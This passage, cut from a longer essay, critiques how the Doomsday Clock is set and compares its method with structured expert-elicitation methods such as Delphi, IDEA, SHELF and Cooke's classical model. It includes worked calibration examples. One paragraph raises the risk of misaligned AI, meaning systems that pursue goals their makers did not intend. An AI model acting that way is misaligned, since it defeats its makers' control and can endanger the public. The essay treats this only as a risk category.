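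The arithmetic is easy, but few institutions bring together the people who could do it. Holz says universities make such work difficult. A student can become a climate expert in a geophysics department, but has no clear path to studying how climate change might lead to political upheaval. A board that includes both climate scientists and nuclear specialists has an advantage in this work.

The example also shows that experts who have found a connection can write down how strong they think it is, whereas the board describes connections in words and leaves out their strength. Rachel Bronson told Esquire Singapore that the final step, which asks experts to set aside all nuance, is "very, very uncomfortable" for them, but that the result gets through to the public in a way scientists usually can't. Yet the connections between dangers are the kind of nuance that the discussion is supposed to bring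 out. The written statement keeps some of that nuance, but a number of seconds can't express any of it.

### Why the board avoids a formula

Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* is a blog post about the January 2016 announcement. In it, John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, said the setting comes from the best judgement of experts who know the subject in detail, not from "some sort of equation". A good argument for this is that somebody would have to choose the weights in an equation, and if those were guesses, the result would look like a measurement without being one.

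Governments could also game a published formula. If the hands moved back for every warhead a country retired, a government could scrap old warheads it no longer wanted and deploy new missiles that the formula did not cover. A board using its judgement would probably notice. However, no money or legal right depends on the Clock, so governments have little reason to game it. Private judgement can also be manipulated, because a member who wanted a dramatic announcement could press for a bigger move without outsiders knowing. There is no evidence that anyone has done so.

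The worry about false precision applies to the Clock itself. The Scientific American writer complained of the "faux precision" of the clock metaphor and wondered whether the board, with only three minutes left, would have to start moving the hands forward in seconds. A year later the board moved them by 30 seconds, and since 2020 it has given the full setting in seconds. A board that distrusts exact figures could announce only that the danger had grown, but this would make a less striking headline than "85 seconds".

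The board can avoid a formula without keeping its method secret. When Scientific American asked how the board reached its decision, Mecklin said the Bulletin doesn't reveal the specifics "just because that's the policy". Bronson advised the psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic, to familiarise himself with the board's "painstaking and serious process". But *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022) describes a team of Stanford undergraduates who each spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives for an ethics competition and couldn't find out how the process worked. They wanted a codebook that translated events into seconds, which would bring back the problems of a formula. The board could instead publish the spread of its members' individual judgements.

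### What a symbol can do

The keepers' best argument for the Clock is that it attracts attention. Benedict worked at the MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, before she joined the Bulletin in 2005. She recalled in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025) that the foundation's communications staff "drooled over the Doomsday Clock". People make fun of the Clock, she said, "but they pay attention to it, and that's the main thing". In 2007 she organised a joint announcement in Britain and the United States with the physicist Stephen Hawking, which CNN broadcast live.

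Vaidyanathan found it hard to improve on the clock. He conceded to the students that it was not a great metaphor for nuclear risk and tried to invent a more rigorous one. His version combined Russian roulette with a standoff among eight to ten players, some of whom might fire by accident, with spare gun parts lying on the floor. He gave up after explaining it for five minutes.

Even the Clock has trouble holding people's attention, though. A sympathetic writer for Common Dreams noted that an announcement of 90 seconds to midnight was front-page news only briefly, and that the Washington Post put it only on the front of its science section.

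Attention is also only the first step. In *Claiming the Doomsday Clock as a Universal Tool*, Haneen Khalid, who attended the November 2022 board meeting as a fellow, called the Clock "a battle cry" meant to move people rather than freeze them into inaction. Whether it does is largely unknown. No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing the Clock changes what people believe or do, and no good study has measured its effect on policy. Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin to study the question systematically.

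The economist Slemrod (1986) tested whether Americans save less when they fear a nuclear war, using the Clock's setting as one measure of that fear. This design can't separate the Clock's influence from that of the news, because a crisis could frighten the public and move the hands at the same time.

Research on public opinion about nuclear weapons is thin more generally. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened more than 18,000 search results and found 256 suitable articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Many were one-off studies, and only 22% of the articles used samples representative of the general population. Just ten used a validated scale to measure the kind of action the Bulletin hopes to inspire, such as signing petitions or donating money.

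Two experiments offer indirect evidence. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* reports a survey experiment in which Americans saw advice on preparing for a nuclear attack in different formats, and infographics worked best. This suggests that presentation matters, but an infographic, unlike a clock face, can explain what to do. In summer 2026, Faber gave some respondents a short text about nuclear weapons and others none (*Findings From An Educational Survey About Nuclear Disarmament*). The texts made almost no difference to their opinions, but with 172 responses across three groups, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

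A symbol might work better when people can connect it to an argument. In *A Timely Prophet*, Vuori (2010) studied the Clock as part of the scientists' long effort to have nuclear weapons treated as a threat to all humanity. He observed that their arguments appealed to reason while the Clock appealed to feeling, and he doubted that an image could establish a new threat without supporting arguments. Bronson seems to agree, since she told the magazine Hero that the Bulletin always tries to connect the Clock with the board's daily work.

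Frightening people can also do harm. Vaidyanathan cites Adam Mount, a defence analyst who had written to people who were having suicidal thoughts because they believed nuclear war was imminent. Bronson gets emails from parents who say the Clock scares their children, and others from people grateful that somebody has acknowledged their fears. Without better research, nobody knows which reaction is more common, or whether either leads people to do anything about the danger.

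### What the defence concedes

If the setting is not a forecast, events can't prove it right or wrong. Critics can't cite the absence of a catastrophe as evidence against a setting of 85 seconds, and the board can't claim a good record. Its authority has to come from its members' knowledge and the quality of their published reasons.

The Bulletin doesn't always keep to this position. Bronson told Esquire that the Clock "represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe". The board warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) that every second of delay "increases the probability of global disaster". Both are claims about probability, even without a number. Benedict's diagnosis is also partly a forecast, since it concerns what could happen if nobody acts.

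When the board says the world is "closer" to midnight, it also claims that the overall danger has grown. A doctor can say that a patient is worse than last year without giving the odds of survival, but only by comparing the patient's condition at both times. To support its claim, the board would have to say which dangers had grown, which had shrunk, and why the increases outweighed the decreases. Its statements describe the growing dangers in detail but don't explain how the board weighed them against the shrinking ones.

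## The case that settings without a method measure nothing

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, thinks the Clock doesn't track any objective indicator of security. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he points out that the hands stood farther from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the "far calmer 2007". The British journalist James Ball wants to see a methodology. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors until 2018, wants the Clock retired. Several conservative writers think it has turned into a campaign against Republican presidents.

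These critics tend to treat three complaints as one: the number has no unit, the procedure behind it is secret, and the judgement is biased. A setting can have any one of these faults without the others. A wine critic who publishes every tasting note and accepts nothing from the vineyards still awards points that nobody can define. A petrol pump measures in litres but can still be rigged to overstate how much it dispenses.

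### The Cuban missile crisis

The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, and at five minutes in 2007. The science writer Chivers (2020) describes how close the crisis came to nuclear war. American crews were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and the political officer agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked them out of it. President Kennedy, who didn't know about Arkhipov, later put the odds of all-out war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even".

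Benedict replies that too little was known at the time. Chivers, who dislikes the Clock, mostly accepts this, since the crisis was over within days and the Bulletin's scientists could not have known what Arkhipov had done. The magazine did respond in print, with a guest editorial by Harrison Brown. In *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette*, Wargowski (2022) still considers that editorial a wake-up call.

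So it is unfair to say that the hands should have moved that October, but the reply doesn't cover what people learned afterwards. Rabinowitch wanted the Clock to reflect "continuous danger", which includes the danger from crises. If a crisis like Cuba comes once every 20 years, and each has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, such crises add about 1.7 percentage points to the average yearly risk. Anyone who later learned how close the 1962 crisis had come to war therefore had a reason to think that seven minutes had been too optimistic all along. Statistical offices revise old figures for economic output when they get better data. The Clock has no revised series, and its setting for 1962 is still seven minutes, although the timeline of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now calls the crisis a "near-catastrophe". The move back to 12 minutes in 1963 may have been in the right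 direction but from the wrong starting point.

The Clock is a poor record of slow trends when compared with the most obvious indicator, the number of warheads. The hands stood at three minutes to midnight in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons, according to The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock*. They now stand at 85 seconds, and the world has something like 13,000. Airminded's blog post *Five to* (2007) found a similar mismatch in earlier decades. By the Clock, the 1960s were the safest period before the early 1990s, yet a serious two-way nuclear war only became possible in the 1960s. In the 1950s, when the hands stood at two or three minutes, the Soviet Union had very few strategic warheads.

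Arsenal size isn't the same as the probability of war, and two governments that talk to each other may be safer, even with more weapons, than two that don't. *The Trouble with Doomsday* (Rühle, 2017) quotes the nuclear strategist Keith Payne, who thought that only nuclear tests and formal arms control seemed to move the Clock's hands. That is too strong, but five of the eight moves away from midnight followed a nuclear treaty. The Clock looks most like a record of how one group of experts saw arms control diplomacy, with other subjects added later.

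The Bulletin also compares the danger in different periods. When an audience member asked in 2018 whether the world was really as dangerous as at the height of the Cold War, its experts answered that periods are hard to compare and that the movement of the hands is what matters, according to NTI's *World Advances Closer to "Doomsday" Second Year in a Row* (2018). But two years later the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the security situation more dangerous than at any earlier time, "even at the height of the Cold War". That comparison includes October 1962, and the board can't use the Clock to make it if it also says the Clock didn't need to measure the danger that month.

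### What a minute stands for

The Clock has never been set earlier than 17 minutes to midnight. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, compares this to a risk scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The Bulletin has never said whether the dial represents a whole day or an hour. Ball is right if it represents a day, because 17 minutes to midnight is 98.8% of the way through a day, but the figure is 72% if it represents an hour, as IMD's dial does.

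A scale can work well while using only a small part of its range. A doctor who took temperatures in kelvin would find a healthy patient at 310 and a feverish one at 313, only 1% higher, but could still detect the fever because the kelvin is a defined unit. Ball's objection is about the Clock's lack of such a unit. Rühle tells of an American professor who asked her students to design their own doomsday clocks. Many put the hands at nine, ten or eleven o'clock. They took nuclear weapons seriously, but had more faith in people's ability to get through difficult situations. The Bulletin's definition of midnight does not rule out their settings.

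Alex Barasch wrote in Slate in 2018 that "putting humanity on a permanent, blanket high-alert isn't helpful" for either policy or science. The alert has not been quite permanent, because the hands stood at ten minutes or more from midnight for about 18 of the Clock's 79 years, though not since 1998. Joseph Cirincione, a veteran of nuclear policy, thinks the present setting is accurate but worries about the crowding near midnight. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), he asked what it would mean to go from 89 seconds to 75. Alexandra Bell, who runs the Bulletin, was asked how long the hands can keep advancing and replied, "We go until midnight." This is a fair answer about a symbol, but it doesn't explain what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean.

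A minute on the Clock became harder to define when the board added dangers that work at different speeds. A nuclear war could happen within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so the Scientific American writer calculated that "one minute" might mean anything from a day to a hundred years. Wellerstein (2023), a historian of nuclear weapons, adds in *Nuclear threats?* that a nuclear crisis can appear within a week and cool off within a year, while climate change neither appears suddenly nor resolves quickly. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained in 2016 that the Clock's "grab bag of threats" can paralyse people, who do better with smaller problems such as preventing accidental detonations.

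The Bulletin replies that the dangers interact, which is true but doesn't give the Clock a unit. Probability could be that unit. In 2026 Daniel Holz, who chairs the board at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave the podcast Doom Debates his personal probability of doom from all causes. He first defined doom as the end of civilisation, with survivors but no electricity or functioning governments, and took the period to be about a century. He would be shocked by anything under 20%, and his estimates peaked at 30% or 40%, perhaps as high as 50%. At a constant hazard rate, 20% to 50% in a century is 0.2% to 0.7% a year, which hardly anyone would guess from a Clock setting of "85 seconds".

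Nuclear war and climate change can both go into Holz's number because each contributes to the probability of the same event. I think Sandberg's objection is still right on a narrower point, that a government can't tell from a total which danger is growing.

Expressing a risk in a unit doesn't create knowledge either. Sandberg (2015), in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, put the chance of nuclear war at 1.4% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 5.1%. Those figures match a textbook calculation that starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then takes account of 70 years without a nuclear war, giving an average estimate of 1/(70 + 2), or 1.4%. Another standard starting assumption, which favours probabilities near 0 and 100%, gives 0.5/(70 + 1), or 0.7%. Sandberg distrusted his result for this sort of reason and thought it might be better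 just to call the risk "unacceptably high". In his view the Clock measures the urgency its keepers feel. "Measures nothing" therefore goes too far, but readers would still need a unit to compare that urgency from one January to the next.

### Reasons that stay in the room

Ball asks where the Clock's formal methodology is and whether anyone has peer-reviewed it. Holz has more or less answered him, telling Doom Debates that the board draws on a lot of expertise and that the last step is "informed discussion and consensus, but there's no math involved". He would like to change this and has begun working on a "doomsday equation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, speaking as executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defended the Clock by saying that data on such rare events are scarce and that the board relies on "solid scientific and geopolitical analysis". Perhaps it does,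 and scarce data are a reason to use judgement, but they don't justify concealing how the board reached its judgements.

In the same interview, the host, Liron Shapira, objected that the board had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Holz answered that "we may not explicitly list it", but that it was definitely one of the reasons the board calls AI a growing concern. When Shapira said that readers of the statement could miss this, Holz said he would reread it. If Holz is right, a danger that many AI researchers consider the most serious helped to set the Clock without appearing among the published reasons.

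### The charge of political bias

The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) gives the most specific example. The board did not move the hands in 2016, when North Korea tested two nuclear weapons and Barack Obama was president. In 2020 it moved them forward and cited Donald Trump's lack of progress with North Korea, which had not tested a weapon for over two years. The timing weakens this example, because the second 2016 test came in September, after that year's January announcement, and the board did move the hands forward at the next one. Nobody outside the board can say how much of that move was due to North Korea.

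The sociologist Anne Hendershott argued in The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had set its programme back by up to two years and should have moved the hands away from midnight. Someone else might expect the strikes to convince Iran that it needs a bomb. The two would disagree about the effect of the strikes, and the board hasn't published enough of its reasoning to show why it took one side.

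Benedict answered the charge in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015. She said that survival is not a political agenda, and that the Bulletin's scientists criticise policies because those policies make self-destruction more likely. That assumes the point the critics dispute. She also claimed that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as towards it, which was wrong, since it had moved away eight times and towards midnight 13 times. She said it had moved away as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats, but it had moved away more often under Republicans, which strengthens her case.

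| Moves from 1947 to January 2015 | Away from midnight | Towards midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Republican president | 6 | 5 |
| Democratic president | 2 | 7 |

The table leaves out the forward move of January 1981, when Jimmy Carter handed over to Ronald Reagan. The parties had held the White House for similar lengths of time, so the table shows no sign of a board hostile to Republicans. All six moves from January 2017 on have been forward, five of them with Trump in office. But he had been president for only days in January 2017 and January 2025, and if each move is assigned to the year before its announcement, three fall under Trump and three under Obama and Joe Biden.

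These counts can't settle whether the board is biased. If one party's presidents really did more dangerous things, an unbiased board would move the hands forward more often under them, and an even record would be evidence of bias.

Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, has a better example in 2010, when he thinks the board moved the hands back to encourage Obama. He says it moved them "several minutes", but it moved them only one. The reasons in the Bulletin's timeline were a climate agreement at Copenhagen and talks about further nuclear cuts, so the board was giving credit for promises. In January 2016, after the much bigger climate agreement in Paris, it chose to wait and see. Obama was president both times, which points to inconsistency more than to partisanship.

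People also disagree about who should judge. Rühle thinks physicists have no special insight into deterrence, and that a Nobel laureate in biology has less to say about it than a lifelong student of strategy. A writer in The Spectator has the opposite complaint, that the Bulletin has added environmentalists, media consultants and an art museum curator to its governing bodies. Krauss is more careful. He largely agreed with the board's recommendations, but argued in the Wall Street Journal that the setting now depended mostly on policy questions, on which "atomic scientists" can't claim scientific authority. Brane Space's *Why Lawrence Krausse Is Wrong On The "Doomsday Clock* (2020), a blog post defending the Clock, quotes the article at length and replies that scientists still know more about these questions than politicians do. Krauss had been less cautious two years earlier, when he and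 the board's chair blamed the Clock's latest move partly on "the failure of President Trump" (Krauss and Rosner, in *We're as close to doomsday today*).

A bias towards alarm seems more likely to me than a partisan one. Pinker quotes the founding purpose of the Bulletin, "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality", which gives the organisation a reason to overstate danger. The Clock has moved forward 12 times and back once since 1991, which could reflect such a bias but could also reflect a world that has become more dangerous.

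### What publication would fix

If the Bulletin published its whole procedure, including each member's view and how the board combined them, it would resolve the complaint about secrecy but not the others.

| Complaint | After publication | IMD's AI Safety Clock |
|---|---|---|
| No unit | Remains, unless the procedure ties settings to probabilities or to described states of the world | Applies: the dial starts at 11pm, but IMD has not described 11pm |
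| Hidden procedure | Disappears | Applies: no scores, weights or named panel |
| Bias | May remain, but outsiders could look for it | Untestable at present |

Publication would let researchers check for bias by testing whether members with different politics judged the same events differently. IMD would face similar questions about bias. It counts American deregulation as a danger, which many supporters of deregulation would dispute, and its technology funding raises a suspicion of commercial bias that the Bulletin mostly avoids. Sandberg's complaint applies less to IMD's clock, which covers only one kind of threat. But the clock would be no better at capturing an event like the Cuban missile crisis, because the AI equivalent of B-59 could happen inside a company's computers, and outsiders might learn of it years later or never.

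Pinker also argues, in an essay adapted from his book, that a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for an event without precedent is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence", which vivid scenarios and the rewards for sounding grave tend to inflate. This objection would apply even to an AI panel that published everything and stated its answers as probabilities. But Pinker's own sorting of threats also depends on subjective confidence, and he gives no procedure for it. He puts annihilation by AI alongside the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, and he calls nuclear war and climate change real.

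## The case for structured elicitation

Steven Pinker is right that a probability for an event without precedent records somebody's confidence. Supporters of structured elicitation accept this and still want a probability. Governments often have to act before anyone can measure what they need to know, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, and experts are the best source they have. Structured elicitation still relies on the experts' judgement, but the organisers write down beforehand what they will ask, how they will ask it and how they will combine the answers. In the strictest version, they also test the experts on questions with known answers.

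The Bulletin's board sets the Clock by discussion and consensus. Discussion can bring out how the dangers interact, but it also has well-known faults. People defer to a famous or forceful colleague. The first figure anyone mentions pulls later answers towards it. Two members can agree that a crisis is "likely" when one means 30% and the other 80%. And a group that has to settle on one answer can sound more certain than its members are.

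### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War. In 1963 two of its researchers, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, described using it to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount.

In a Delphi study, an organiser sends all the experts the same written questions. The experts typically don't meet, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names. The experts then revise their answers privately, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

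Delphi keeps estimates anonymous so that experts can't tell which one came from a Nobel laureate and defer to it. Answering alone in the first round also keeps them from anchoring on a colleague's figure. But from the second round on they can see where the majority stands, and some may move towards it without having learned anything. A narrower spread of estimates in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the group has got closer to the truth.

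Written summaries are also a slow way to find out that two experts have read a question differently. The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Melbourne helped to develop, deals with this by putting a conversation between two private estimates. Its name lists the steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question and answers it alone, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes.
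2. Discuss. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts compare their evidence and their reading of the question.
3. Estimate. Each expert answers again in private.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second answers by a formula, usually an average.

An expert asked how many of a country's hospitals ransomware will shut down next year might say at least two, at most 30, probably eight, and be 80% sure of the range. Thinking about the extremes first makes experts less likely to anchor on their best guess. Letting them choose their own level of confidence should reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow.

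The discussion is meant to catch vague wording. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, a study that used IDEA to score emerging issues, sought a shared understanding of terms but not consensus on the scores. It kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to avoid peer pressure. As *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* points out, the experts never have to agree, because a formula combines their final estimates.

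The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, asks experts to reach agreement. Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, designed it for small groups with a trained facilitator. The experts first read the same dossier of evidence, so that they don't rely too heavily on what they happen to remember. Each then privately gives a plausible range, a median (the value the truth is equally likely to be above or below) and usually two values in between. The facilitator plots the resulting curves side by side, and the group discusses why they differ.

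Finally, the group agrees on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts can keep their own opinions, which makes compromise easier, but a forceful member can still dominate the negotiation, so much depends on the facilitator. SHELF would change the habits of the Bulletin's board less than the other methods would, since the board already meets, reads evidence and seeks consensus, but its members would have to write down their own estimates before they talked.

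### Roger Cooke's classical model

An expert can follow all these steps carefully and still be bad at estimating. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, began publishing a way to test how well experts estimate. His method, called the classical model, mixes target questions, which the organisers want answered, with seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon know. Each expert's answers to the seed questions determine how much weight their answers to the target questions get.

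Good seed questions resemble the targets. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a panel that estimated future changes in food prices, with seed questions about past changes. The CDC, the American public health agency, asked its panel on foodborne illness how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

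For each question, every expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These are the values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They divide the number line into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Suppose Carla answers ten seed questions. Two true answers fall below her 5% quantile, two fall above her 95% quantile, and three fall in each of the middle intervals. Her observed proportions are s = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Cooke measures the gap between s and p with a quantity called relative information:

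I(s, p) = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

| Interval | Expected share, p | Observed share, s | s × ln(s / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| Sum, I(s, p) | | | 0.31 |

The test statistic is 2N·I(s, p), where N is the number of seed questions. For Carla it is 2 × 10 × 0.31, or about 6.2. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the exact proportions by chance, and their statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to one, so the fourth follows from the others. A perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of 6.2 or more about 10% of the time.

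Carla's calibration score is therefore 0.10. The score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, so higher is better. The true answer fell outside her range on four of the ten questions, when it should have done so on only one. This suggests overconfidence, but ten questions are too few to prove it. With the same proportions over 20 questions, the statistic would double and the score would fall to about 0.006. Experts' scores can therefore be compared only after adjusting for the number of questions, as Cooke explains in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

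Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. An expert whose ranges were absurdly wide would catch all ten answers, and if half of them fell on each side of the median, the score would be 0.55. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes an interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, adds 10% at each end, and calculates how much more concentrated an expert's answer is than a flat distribution over that whole interval:

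information = sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the range that each interval covers. If the range runs from 0 to 100 and Carla says 40, 50 and 60, then r = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) and she scores 1.15. Dev, who says 20, 50 and 80, scores 0.23. The final information score is the average over all seed questions.

An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score if the calibration score is above a cut-off, and zero otherwise. Suppose that one of Dev's ten true answers fell below his 5% quantile, four fell between that and his median, five fell between his median and his 95% quantile, and none fell above it. His calibration score is then 0.68. If the widths above are typical of their answers, Carla's weight is 0.10 × 1.15 = 0.12 and Dev's is 0.68 × 0.23 = 0.16, so Dev would count for 57% of the combined answer and Carla for 43%. With a cut-off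 of 0.2, Carla's weight would be zero and the combined answer would be Dev's alone.

The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. The cut-off also removes an incentive to game the test, because experts can then maximise their expected long-run score only by stating what they really believe. In practice, calibration matters far more than information because the best and worst experts on a panel generally differ in calibration by a factor of 10,000 or more, while information scores vary much less.

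The organisers then average the experts' probabilities, not their quantiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the probabilities gives a wide distribution that reflects their disagreement.

Anonymity can't stop the public from trusting a panel because of its members' reputations, but Cooke's classical model guards against this. Cooke wrote in Resources magazine that good forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons". Under his model, the Nobel laureates whom the Bulletin consults would answer the same seed questions as everyone else, and some would probably get no weight. Of the 530 experts in 49 studies conducted since 2006, only 140 had a calibration score above 0.05.

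### How much structure improves the answers

The most direct evidence comes from experiments comparing Delphi with ordinary meetings, which Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. They were also more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. These results are encouraging, but the studies are few, and many of the participants were students answering general knowledge questions. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured methods.

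IDEA has done well in tests on questions whose answers the participants did not know. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people with varying expertise to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef and assigned them at random to eight groups. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individuals' estimates, and the second round improved both. In the replicability study, five groups of five people judged whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. They judged 84% of the findings correctly.

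Neither test included groups that talked freely and then agreed on an answer. The tests show that IDEA can produce good judgements about things that people later measure, but not how much the protocol contributed. A simple average of judgements from 25 informed people might have done nearly as well.

Asking experts for a range helps even when only a single figure is needed. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared several ways of combining the answers to 580 seed questions from the 49 studies. The usual practice is to average the experts' best guesses. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true answer of 200.

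Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were and keeping that information when combining their answers. Performance weights cut the error by only about another 11%, and that was measured on questions also used to set the weights.

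### The dispute over performance weights

Researchers agree that experts perform differently on seed questions, but dispute whether those differences predict performance on other questions. In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens reported that performance weights had beaten equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes two good objections to this result. Cooke and Goossens judged the combined panels by the same formula that had set the weights, and they used the same seed questions, which usually favours performance weights.

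Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tried a fairer test that year. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked the prediction for the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights with 28 studies, and then none with 40.

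Cooke replied that removing single questions is biased against his method, and illustrated the bias with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined probability of tails is 50%. Removing one tail leaves heads ahead by one, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The test then scores the panel on the removed tail. The same happens in reverse when a head is removed, so in every test the panel gives the removed result a probability of 32% instead of 50%.

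Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, avoided most of this by splitting the seed questions into larger groups. They took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with four to 21 experts and seven to 17 seed questions. For each study they calculated weights from 80% of the questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Ten questions, for example, can be split into eight and two in 45 ways. Cooke and his co-authors later extended the test to 49 studies, including the original 33.

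| Test | Questions used to judge the weights | Studies in which performance weights won |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | The ones that set the weights | 44 of 45 |
| Clemen | One held back at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Colson and Cooke | The ones that set the weights | 32 of 33 |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% held back | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% held back | 42 of 49 |

If the weights made no difference, a result as good as 26 of 33 would happen about one time in 1,000. So the advantage is real, but it is smaller than the earliest figures implied and doesn't appear in every study. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, equal weights did better no matter what share of the questions was used to set the weights.

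Performance weights won on the combined score because their ranges were much narrower. On the questions held back, Cooke and colleagues found an average calibration score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. An engineer deciding how thick to make a wall may gladly accept slightly less reliable ranges in return for much narrower ones. But a panel warning about catastrophes might prefer the wider, slightly more reliable range, since the public has more to lose from false confidence than from a range as wide as 0.1% to 5%.

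The weights can be very unstable too. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and his colleagues calculated the weights from different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received none of the weight with some sets and all of it with others. They conclude that the tests validate the method, but not any particular set of weights.

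A test of 49 studies gives better evidence that differences in experts' skill are more than luck. For each study, researchers shuffled the answers at random among the experts 1,000 times, creating panels whose members differed only by chance. If the real experts also differed only by chance, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that chance could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Cooke co-authored both large tests, but the data are public and others can rerun the analysis.

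Cooke's formula also treats seed questions as independent, like separate coin tosses, but the answers to questions from one field often depend on the same thing. This problem is particularly serious for AI. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, looked at a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge in attacks would make an expert wrong on many of them at once.

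Calleo estimates that those 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In two other studies, 18 questions were equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and 20 to about 11. The estimates depend heavily on assumptions, and for the 21 questions they range from eight to 15. If Carla's ten questions were equivalent to only six, her statistic would fall from 6.2 to 3.7 and her score would rise from 0.10 to 0.29, so she would look much less overconfident on the same answers.

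The correction makes the scores fairer, but in Calleo's simulations, panels with corrected weights did only about as well on new questions as panels with the original weights, or slightly worse. The simulations also give a reason to leave out the cut-off that Cooke recommends, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Performance weights reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights when there was no cut-off, but gained little or nothing when there was one.

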